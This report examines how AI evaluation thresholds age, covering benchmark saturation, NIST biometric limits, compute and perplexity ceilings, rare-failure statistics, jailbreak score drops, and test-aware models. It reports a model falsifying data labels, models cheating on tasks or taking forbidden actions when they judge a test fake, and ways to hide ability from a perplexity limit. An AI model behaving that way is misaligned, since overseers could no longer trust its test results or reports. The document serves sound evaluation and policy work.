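Equal proportional increases in task length can reflect different amounts of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

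AI performance on real work may lag well behind the benchmark trend. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates extrapolated from benchmark scores with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the estimated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. If this were only a delay, a factor of 33 would amount to five doublings, or about 22 months. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. A pass mark based on real work might therefore last longer than the table suggests.

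METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), supports the same conclusion. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that call for judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, for example, its staff considered none of the designs useful. A pass mark for writing code is therefore likely to become obsolete sooner than one for judging an ambiguous benefit claim.

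### How long tests last

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of hard mathematics problems, shows how quickly a difficult test can become obsolete. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of the benchmark in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning that it no longer separated the leading systems. Epoch AI had revised the tier in the meantime, so the scores are not exactly comparable, but the revision is unlikely to explain a rise of more than 90 points. The rise took 14 months, so an 18-month ISO project begun at launch would still have been unfinished.

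METR has had similar trouble with its own tasks. It published its first measurements in March 2025. When it enlarged the task set in January 2026, it noted that few of the tasks were still beyond the latest models. By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and in November it added much longer tasks.

These tests might be exceptional, so a broader sample is useful. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 text benchmarks that were between 1 and 114 months old. They compared the best and fifth-best scores on each one:

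saturation index = exp[−(gap between the scores ÷ standard error of the gap)²]

The index is close to 1 if the gap is small compared with the measurement error, and close to 0 if it is large. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation (an index of at least 0.7). The share was 42.9% among benchmarks released in the previous two years and 54.5% among those more than five years old. This difference was not statistically significant, but the 42.9% figure is notable even so, because ISO normally reviews a standard only every five years.

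The count of 29 depends on how the researchers estimated the error. They treated a test of *n* questions as if it had only √*n*, so that a few very large benchmarks would not dominate the results. Under this method, a 1,000-question test with scores near 90% counts as saturated if its top five systems are within about 4.5 points of one another. Using all 1,000 questions in the formula would lower that limit to about 0.8 points. When the researchers tried the full number, the order of the benchmarks changed little, but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same category. The study's ranking of benchmarks by saturation is therefore more reliable than its count of saturated benchmarks.

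Saturation is also different from an obsolete pass mark. If the top five systems on a 1,000-question test all score about 60%, the saturation index is high, but none of them would meet a 90% pass mark. If their scores are spread between 91% and 99%, the test still separates them, but all five pass.

Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the formula gives them a smaller error. Tests written by experts also seemed to last longer. Keeping the questions private made no meaningful difference, but the sample had only four private tests, too few to be conclusive. Even when secrecy prevents leaks, systems can still become good enough to answer the questions without having seen them. Akhtar and colleagues point out that saturation is good news when a valid test has a narrow, clearly defined subject and systems have mastered it.

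### If progress speeds up

The arithmetic above assumes a steady doubling time. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

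If task length followed the same course, its doubling time would halve. A committee that cut its revision time from three years to 18 months would then see task length grow by the same factor during a revision as it did before.

This evidence has weaknesses. Part of it is a 1.9-fold acceleration in Anthropic's AECI benchmark scores, which do not measure task length. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence of what caused the acceleration. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

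The published scores also allow a milder interpretation. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) replots them and finds that they fit quite well with a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. On that reading, scores would grow as much during an 18-month revision as they used to in 29 months, plus the jump.

### A biometric limit from 2017 to 2025

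NIST SP 800-63B, which covers logging in to US government services, has long set a numerical threshold for biometrics such as fingerprints and faces. The threshold limits the false-match rate, which is how often a system accepts the wrong person. A vendor can lower this rate by requiring a closer resemblance, but that raises the false non-match rate, which is how often the system rejects the right person. Either rate therefore means little without the other.

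A 2016 draft of NIST's federal authentication guidelines allowed one false match in 1,000, according to Biometric Update's *NIST intros new changes to federal system authentication guidelines*, and NIST kept this limit in the final edition of June 2017. The best face-recognition algorithms could do far better. In July 2017, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka reported NIST's tests of 27 algorithms in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*. At one false match in a million, a thousand times stricter than the limit, the third-best algorithm missed 6.6% of visa photos.

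Accuracy then improved quickly. By August 2020, the best algorithms missed only 0.25% to 0.35% of visa photos at a false match rate of one in a million, according to Biometric Update's *Deep Glint and VisionLabs lead latest NIST biometric facial verification report*. Comparing them with the third-best algorithm of 2017 slightly exaggerates the gain. Accuracy was also high in a separate type of test, which searches for a face among millions. In results from February 2023, Idemia's algorithm was correct 99.88% of the time in a mugshot test with 12 million faces, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*.

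The limit stayed at 1 in 1,000 throughout. NIST asked for initial comments on a revision in June 2020, published drafts in December 2022 and August 2024, and received nearly 6,000 comments on the two drafts. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) changed the limit to 1 in 10,000 in July 2025, eight years after the previous edition. The Kantara Initiative, which certifies services against the guidelines, published matching criteria nearly a year later, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*.

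The new limit did not require state-of-the-art performance. The 2025 edition also recommends that systems miss fewer than 5% of genuine users. In the 2017 tests by Grother and colleagues, ten of the 27 algorithms already met both limits on visa photos, and six did so on selfies. The new false-match limit is harder to meet in one respect, because it now applies to each demographic group separately, whereas the 2017 results are overall rates.

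Error rates also depend on the choice of photos. At a false match rate of one in 10,000, one of the leading algorithms of 2017 missed 1.4% of selfies but 31.9% of "wild" photos, which resembled those in newspapers. A low error rate on posed photos therefore does not show that a system can recognize faces reliably in other kinds of photos.

The same rule also shows why a stricter threshold may not be enough. NIST measures false matches using impostors who make no effort, such as a stranger who looks into the camera of a stolen phone. A thief could instead hold up a photograph of the owner, but the 2025 edition states that the false-match rate "does not account for active impersonation attacks". Identity Week's *NIST updates biometric requirements in digital ID doc* reports that an earlier version only recommended that systems detect such attacks. Detection is now compulsory for face recognition,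 and systems should accept fewer than 7% of the attacks in a test.

Attackers can also bypass the camera and feed a false image straight into the system. A test that only presents faces and photographs to a camera would not cover this, so the new edition adds separate measures, such as checking that the camera is genuine. NIST set no numerical threshold for voice recognition and forbade using it to log in.

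### Numbers based on harm

Some old thresholds don't need replacing. A bridge's weight limit depends on what the bridge can carry, so it doesn't need to change when engineers build better lorries. Similarly, a committee might base a pass mark on how many errors the public can tolerate. If every system eventually passes, the rule has succeeded. But a pass mark based on what good systems could achieve in a particular year becomes obsolete when systems improve.

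SP 800-63B contains an example of each. It normally lets a user fail no more than 100 times in a row with one login method before the service disables that method. NIST explains that it chose 100 to balance the chance of a correct guess against the inconvenience of recovering a locked account. A six-digit code has a million possible values, so the chance of guessing it within 100 attempts is

100 ÷ 1,000,000 = 1 in 10,000

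A faster computer does not improve the odds of guessing a code, because the service limits the number of attempts. That limit should remain adequate as long as codes have six digits and a risk of 1 in 10,000 per account is acceptable.

Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance* attributes the tighter false-match limit, by contrast, to better technology and to NIST's wish to match other standards, such as the certification programme of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group. A false-match rate of 1 in 1,000 let in the same share of casual impostors in 2025 as in 2017, but by 2025 vendors could offer better protection at little cost, so NIST could reasonably set a stricter limit.

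The two examples support the argument, but the distinction lies in the reasons for a number, not in the number itself. NIST could have derived the false-match limit from harm. The 2025 edition allows at most 50 failed biometric attempts in a row if a system has no defence against photographs and similar tricks. If each attempt were independent, an impostor's chance of getting in within 50 attempts would be

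1 − (1 − 0.0001)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5%

If attempts were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 4.9% under the old limit and 0.5% under a limit of 1 in 10,000. Real attempts are not independent, since a close lookalike will probably succeed repeatedly. An agency that could tolerate 0.5% but not 4.9% would have a reason to require 1 in 10,000, but not to tighten the limit each time algorithms improved.

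Even a limit derived from harm can become outdated when capability growth increases the scale of attacks or use. The calculation for six-digit codes gives the risk to one account, but an attacker who makes 100 guesses on each of a million accounts will break into about 100 of them, and automation makes such an attack easier. Unintended harm can grow in the same way, because better systems tend to attract more use. If a fraud-screening system performs so well that a whole country adopts it instead of a single office, it will wrongly accuse far more people at the same error rate.

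A limit based on harm also doesn't protect against a metric that has stopped tracking the goal. The false-match rate would not account for the thief with a photograph, whether NIST had based its limit on harm or on the technology of the day.

A later committee can tell whether a threshold needs to change only if it knows how the threshold was chosen. NIST explains its 100-attempt limit in one sentence, which is enough for a later committee to repeat the calculation with longer codes or more accounts. The section of the same document that sets the false-match limit at 1 in 10,000 does not explain that figure.

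## Ceilings on training compute and perplexity

Unlike a pass mark, a ceiling rewards a developer for a low reading. The developer can get one by making the measured quantity look smaller than it is, or by improving the system in ways the rule does not count. Taxes on engine size, for example, gave carmakers a reason to fit turbochargers to small engines, which added power without raising the tax. Improving a system this way is not cheating, and a developer may do it for ordinary commercial reasons.

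A ceiling also puts the most pressure on developers with the most powerful systems, rather than on those just short of the threshold, as a pass mark does. These developers usually have the most money and expertise to use to stay below it.

The best-known AI ceilings are based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed another, based on how well a model predicts text.

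### The EU and California thresholds

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model for dangerous behaviour, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations of training compute. A developer that trains a model above the threshold must publish a report when it releases the model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. If its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, it must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure. Illinois also has a frontier AI law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as dealing with transparency, safety frameworks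 and incident reporting.

Both laws impose duties on developers who exceed their compute thresholds, but neither prohibits exceeding them. Ten thousand Nvidia H100 chips, each doing about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would reach 10²⁵ operations in 29 days and 10²⁶ in 290.

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, writes that frontier AI laws largely assume that more pretraining at a larger scale is the path to more advanced capabilities. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a vast amount of text. Compute is also easy to estimate in advance. A common approximation for pretraining is

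operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where tokens are the words and pieces of words that the model learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10²⁴ operations. Its developer would therefore know before training began that pretraining would end just under the EU line. No test of the model's abilities can give an answer that early.

### Capability growth that the count misses

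Better algorithms let developers do more with the same compute. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls such a gain a "compute multiplier" in an essay that Willison quotes. With a multiplier of 2, a developer can reach the same score on a coding task for $5 million instead of $10 million. Three twofold improvements would reduce a training run from 8 × 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁶, which no longer exceeds the California threshold.

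Reinforcement learning, or practice with rewards, further weakened the link between training compute and capability. California's definition expressly counts the compute used for it, but it seems to have added a lot of capability for that compute. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. At roughly the same time, developers turned to reinforcement learning and to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The timing is consistent with these changes causing the speedup but does not prove that they did.

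Reasoning models also use much of their computation after training, when they answer users. Neither law counts this computation. A developer could train a model to just below either threshold and then make it more capable by letting it use more computation for each answer.

A count of one model's training compute may also leave out experiments, which use most of the compute AI companies pay for, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*. It adds that a shortage of compute pushes companies to look for more efficient methods. A strict ceiling might have the same effect, which would make the ceiling obsolete sooner.

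By December 2026 these gaps were affecting leading models. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote on X that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and in many cases far fewer. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, he was including models that had advanced the frontier. Anthropic seems to have expected otherwise in March 2025, when it told Willison (2025) that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ model but that future models would be much bigger.

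According to 凤凰网, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a developer may be able to stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10²⁶, even if it puts no limits on its own research.

### Compute as a first filter

A first filter only has to pick out the models that deserve a closer look, and training compute does this easily and early. Compute is also hard to understate by much, because an inspector can check the declared figure against bills for chips and electricity. And since a run of 10²⁵ operations costs millions of dollars, a small company will not exceed that threshold by accident.

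Subjecting a weak model to some unnecessary testing and paperwork is a much less serious mistake than setting a threshold that may let a powerful model escape scrutiny altogether. The EU partly addresses both mistakes by letting the Commission designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as posing systemic risk, and by letting the developer of a model above that threshold argue that it poses none. California's law allows neither, so the defence of compute as a first filter suits the EU rule better.

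Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ for large developers rather than removing it, which would presumably bring more of its own models under the rules. The lower threshold would also become outdated. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every year, a tenfold cut in the threshold would offset about 3.3 years of progress.

### How perplexity works

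Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a piece of text. At each step the model gives a probability to every possible next token. If p₁ is the probability it gave to the token that really came first, p₂ to the second, and so on up to N tokens, then

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

Suppose a model gives the three words of a sentence probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The log-perplexity is 1.39 and the perplexity is 4, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. Lower values are better. Researchers also call log-perplexity the "loss", or the "pretraining loss" when the model has only been through pretraining.

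Log-perplexity depends on how the developer's software splits text into tokens. If a model's total log loss on a passage is 90, its log-perplexity is 0.90 with 100 tokens and 0.75 with 120, though the model predicts the passage equally well. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead avoids this problem.

A model with lower perplexity can make fewer correct predictions. For example, two models might each choose between two words ten times. The first gives the right word a probability of 51% every time, so it gets all ten right, with a log-perplexity of 0.67. The second gives the right word 99% nine times and 40% once, so it gets one wrong, yet its log-perplexity is only 0.10. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) prove in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* that choosing models by perplexity can favour the less accurate one.

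### Pachocki's proposal for common limits

On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity as a shared measure for safety standards. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that the many methods of modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict text. On this view, perplexity tracks the source of a model's abilities, whereas each benchmark tests only some of them. Perplexity also saturates less easily than a benchmark, and developers can measure it before the riskier stage of reinforcement learning begins.

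Pachocki wants companies to publish comparable figures and then agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Each company would commit not to cross a limit until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour to an agreed standard, for example with new tools for monitoring a model's written reasoning. Because perplexity falls as models improve, this ceiling on capability would be set as a minimum perplexity.

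To support the idea, Pachocki published the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models and linked the values to abilities, as 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*, sets out:

| Log-perplexity | What appeared at about that level |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | Fluent conversation (GPT-3.5) |
| 0.91 | Effective step-by-step reasoning (GPT-4) |
| Below 0.8 | Transformative ability in cybersecurity and advanced mathematics |
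| 0.76 | Solutions to a series of long-open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | New abilities that nobody yet has a way to test (a forecast) |

The table pairs numbers with abilities after the fact, except in the last row. A committee cannot use it to predict which abilities will come with which number, and so cannot use it to decide where to set a limit.

### METR's reading of OpenAI's curve

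OpenAI measured the log-perplexity of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the results. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range for the speedup as four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

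The difference between the two rates matters to anyone setting a limit. OpenAI's unreleased November model stood at 0.732, and Pachocki expects models at 0.70 to have abilities that nobody can test. The company would take about 17 months to get there at the earlier rate, but two and a half months at the recent one.

But the recent rate may not last. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once, which would make the steep part of the curve mostly catch-up. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, since recent models train more heavily on code. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its sample was small.

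METR was also puzzled that neither the ECI nor its own capability index shows a matching break in 2026. In a note of 5 December, three of its researchers suggested that models also differ in how well they use a long written answer, a skill that improves benchmark scores but that perplexity does not measure. The opposite mismatch occurred in 2024, when the ECI began to rise faster while OpenAI's loss hardly moved. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed that acceleration.

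### Capability gains at the same perplexity

Kaplan replied to Pachocki on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

The most basic is that pretraining loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, which comes later. Kaplan compares OpenAI's published losses with the models' scores on the AECI, Anthropic's in-house version of the ECI:

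| Model | Log-perplexity | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279 on Anthropic's own data, while their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5.

Pachocki had already conceded that perplexity leaves out advances made after pretraining, so the open question is how much progress would continue under a limit. Vladimir Ivanov, a researcher, estimated this from open-weight models, whose developers let anyone download them. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, took 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov measured the perplexity of each base model, meaning the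 model before any later training, on text newer than anything the models had learned from. The next step was to fit a formula:

ECI score = a + b × log-perplexity + c × release date

The coefficient *c* measures how fast scores rise among models with equal perplexity. It was 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0), which is 52% (interval 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year by which the best open-weight scores rose over the same period. The result hardly changed whether Ivanov used computer code, web pages or other text, which counts somewhat against Ord's suspicion.

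If the estimate carries over to the leading companies, a perplexity limit would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov says this is far from certain. The sample is small, and no developer in it was working under a limit. With pretraining capped, companies would put more money into other methods, and the share could rise well above 52%. It could also fall if reinforcement learning gives smaller and smaller gains on a base model that never improves. Since *c* covers everything that changed with time, part of the 6.9 points may come from training on benchmark-style tasks.

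### Making a model look worse

Kaplan's next objection is that ceilings encourage a Goodhart effect. A developer can raise its measured loss by changing how it winds down the last phase of pretraining, by training the model for something other than next-token prediction, or by leaving the test data in a different format from the training data. Reinforcement learning could then produce as good a product as before. Customers do not pay for low perplexity, so the developer loses almost nothing. By contrast, a company could look weak on an index of finished models only by selling a worse product or lying.

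Ivanov and Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, both give an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z gives every word containing it a probability of zero, which makes its perplexity infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. A milder version would be harder to spot. Suppose a model gave a probability of only 1 in 10,000 to 1% of the tokens in a test, when it could have predicted them almost with certainty. Its log-perplexity would rise by

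0.01 × ln(10,000) ≈ 0.09

which would take it from 0.76 to 0.85 and, on paper, undo about seven months of progress at OpenAI's recent rate.

Larsen and colleagues propose that auditors read the training code and data, and train the model a little further to bring out any ability its developer had hidden. They admit that the line between gaming the threshold and making legitimate changes may be unclear, because a company can have good reasons to change its tokens or its training objective.

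A ceiling removes the usual motive for training on leaked test text, since doing so would lower a model's perplexity and bring its developer closer to the limit. Developers might instead leave harmless text that resembles the test out of their training data.

### Whether a limit would push developers towards riskier methods

Kaplan also warns that a cap on pretraining would lead companies to apply heavier reinforcement learning to smaller base models. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, simulated tasks in which a model earns rewards, and a mistake in one can teach the model to misbehave for a higher score. In Kaplan's experience, stronger base models learn good behaviour more readily. In Anthropic's automated audits of four models that had the same training after pretraining, the score for misaligned behaviour fell as the base models grew, from 3.19 for Claude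 Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved better only because auditors were testing it. The four models also had the same later training, so they don't show what happens when a company makes up for a small base model with much more reinforcement learning, which is the case that worries Kaplan.

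OpenAI worries, conversely, that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read. Kaplan accepts that this is happening but expects the monitoring models to improve too.

The two companies' positions are closer than the exchange suggests. Pachocki asked for limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add an index of finished models' capabilities, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators working inside each company would test unreleased models, and a company might wait some days before using a new model for its own research.

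Larsen and colleagues think even a simple perplexity limit would do more good than harm, since obvious gaming would probably be discovered and companies could then amend the rule. They worry more that research on better algorithms would continue while the limit was in force. A company that left the agreement, or a rival that stole its methods, could then use all of that progress at once. They would therefore restrict the research too, and would have a third party judge compliance, a role that Pachocki's proposal does not assign.

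## What a pass does and does not show

Suppose a chatbot has passed a test with a 90% pass mark. None of the questions had leaked, and the developer did not train for them. A hospital that wants to use the chatbot still has to get from "it passed" to "it is safe enough". That step relies on several premises:

- The test had enough questions to reveal the failures that matter.
- The questions resemble what patients and staff will ask.
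- Either nobody will try to make the chatbot misbehave, or the test included such attempts.
- The chatbot behaves in the hospital as it did in the test.
- The chatbot has not changed since the test.

The pass mark must also be strict enough for the purpose, which is a judgement about acceptable harm that no test result can settle.

### Rare failures and the rule of three

Some failures should almost never happen, such as recommending a fatal dose. For these a committee might require a system to get through 1,000 trials without a single failure. If the system fails in a share *p* of cases, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves plausible, set this chance to 5%:

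(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when *p* is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. With 1,000 clean trials, the limit is about 3,000 failures per million uses. The true rate may be far lower, but a system that fails this often would still produce a clean result one time in 20. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million clean trials.

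Some failures are so rare that a test of ordinary size can miss them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's report on its safety tests of that model, includes a result from Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. In a simulated research task, the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. At that rate, a test of 200 runs would miss the behavior 71% of the time, and one of 1,000 runs would miss it 18% of the time.

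OpenAI also replayed 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff. Its monitoring software found no behaviour of the most severe kind, in which an action forms part of a wider harmful plan. By the rule of three, the rate could still be as high as 55 per million tasks, and that limit covers only behaviour the monitor can detect.

The trials must also be independent. Anthropic had a set of tests for blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime, which it said consisted of "many similar variants of three core scenarios" (quoted in Willison, 2025). If a model's behaviour depended entirely on the scenario, 1,000 such runs would count as only three independent trials. With three trials the exact formula gives a limit of 63%, so a clean result would show very little.

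### Questions unlike those in use

A failure rate depends on the mix of questions. Suppose a chatbot fails on 1% of ordinary health questions and on 20% of questions about combining medicines. If 5% of the test questions are about combining medicines, it fails about 2% of the test and meets a 95% pass mark. In a pharmacy where half the questions are about combining medicines, it would fail on 10.5% overall.

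The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" between tests before release and behaviour in the real world. In one medical study it cites, models with strong benchmark scores still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers in a set of more than 300,000 real interactions. Good scores therefore do not rule out harm, but without knowing what share of the answers were unsafe or ambiguous, we cannot tell how far off the scores were.

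A test can also make a system look worse than it is in ordinary use. OpenAI builds some safety tests from conversations that its existing models handled badly, and warns that error rates on them do not represent average traffic. These tests are useful for comparing one model with the next, but a buyer who wants to know how often users will be harmed needs a sample of ordinary conversations.

### Scores under attack

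Some users try to get round a system's safety rules, which is known as jailbreaking. It can be as simple as putting a harmful request in the past tense. MLCommons, an industry body that publishes AI benchmarks, measured how much jailbreaking lowers a safety score.

In *AILuminate Security*, Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) tested 39 text systems on 1,200 prompts covering 12 hazards, including violent crime, self-harm and privacy, then on versions of those prompts rewritten with well-known attack tactics. The share of acceptable answers fell from 79.89% to 60.07%. Every system did worse under attack, and 35 dropped at least one grade on MLCommons' five-grade scale. In a smaller trial with five systems that also accept images, the share fell from 83.25% to 57.98%.

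The averages understate what a determined attacker could do, because they weight every tactic equally, while an attacker can try several and keep using whichever works. All but one of the tactics cut at least one system's score by more than 30 points.

Part of the 20-point fall in the average score under attack may come from errors by the automatic judge. On a sample of answers to attack prompts, it wrongly rejected 29.7% of the acceptable answers and wrongly accepted 17.1% of the unacceptable ones. At those error rates, a system that gave only acceptable answers would score about 70% under attack. The average score on plain prompts was nearly 80%, so the judge probably made fewer such errors on those. The fall is therefore good evidence that attacks lead to more unacceptable answers, but it is a poor estimate of the size of that effect.

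The results are also a year old and cover only open-weight models, which Goel and colleagues did not name. MLCommons had planned a full version for early 2026. Instead, in February it published a method for classifying attacks, which included no new scores and which it described as "not a Benchmark release" (MLCommons, 2026).

Leading models have since become harder to attack. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against instructions hidden in outside material, such as a web page that an agent reads. The model resisted 99.79% of these attacks, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. Still, if each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, an attacker would have even odds of succeeding at least once after 330 attempts:

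1 − 0.9979³³⁰ ≈ 0.50

For this reason, an average score is a poor basis for a pass mark on security. In another test, OpenAI gives the attacker a fixed number of attempts and counts the model as successful only if it withstands all of them. A standard could do the same, though the committee would have to decide how many attempts a real attacker would make.

### Systems that recognise a test

Language models can often tell that a conversation is a test, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says this has become more common since January 2025. In October 2025, Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had said it suspected a test in about 13% of transcripts from an automated assessment. Anthropic still considered the model safe, but called the result an "urgent sign" that its test scenarios needed to be more realistic. It later withheld the full results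 of its blackmail, murder and framing tests for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had recognised them as tests.

In 2026, Apollo found higher rates of models mentioning that they were being tested. GPT-6 Astra did so in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. At a higher setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Because Astra mentioned being tested so often and Apollo had only three days for its tests, Apollo believes that the low rates of misbehaviour it observed are not substantial evidence about the model in either direction.

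Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of US models within a few months. The laboratory Neo Research made the finding, which covered Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to Constantin (2026) in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*.

A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. For Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, researchers used a tool that turns a model's internal activity into written descriptions. In one long simulated conversation with a user who had come to depend heavily on the model, the descriptions referred to scoring and grading, although neither the prompts nor the model's replies did.

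How well models recognise that they are being tested depends heavily on the kind of test. In the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute asked models to tell its test runs from real use of a coding tool. The models did little better than chance when the test runs consisted of ordinary tasks, but they could pick out tests of whether a model would sabotage research. A standard for routine work may therefore be easier to test realistically than one for rare, dramatic misbehaviour.

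If a system behaves better when it recognises a test, its score will be inflated, much as if the questions had leaked. A system that recognises 40% of the questions as test questions, and gives acceptable answers to 99% of those and 85% of the rest, will score 90.6%. It would meet a 90% pass mark, but users would get acceptable answers only 85% of the time.

But systems do not always behave better in tests. The evidence so far points in several directions:

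- In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), adding one line that called the task a benchmark cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%. The same line hardly affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative and comes from a single task.
- Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, gave harmful requests to 35 open-weight models. Telling the models that a grader would assess the answer lowered their average compliance by 4.8 percentage points. Telling them that the situation was real lowered it by 5.8 points, so the models were not simply behaving better for an examiner.
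- Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for changed its score substantially, upwards if the stated purpose was correct and downwards if it was wrong.

Anthropic's researchers also found cases in which Mythos 5.1 seemed to think that its surroundings were fake and took a forbidden action. A model may therefore act carelessly in a test because it believes nothing is at stake.

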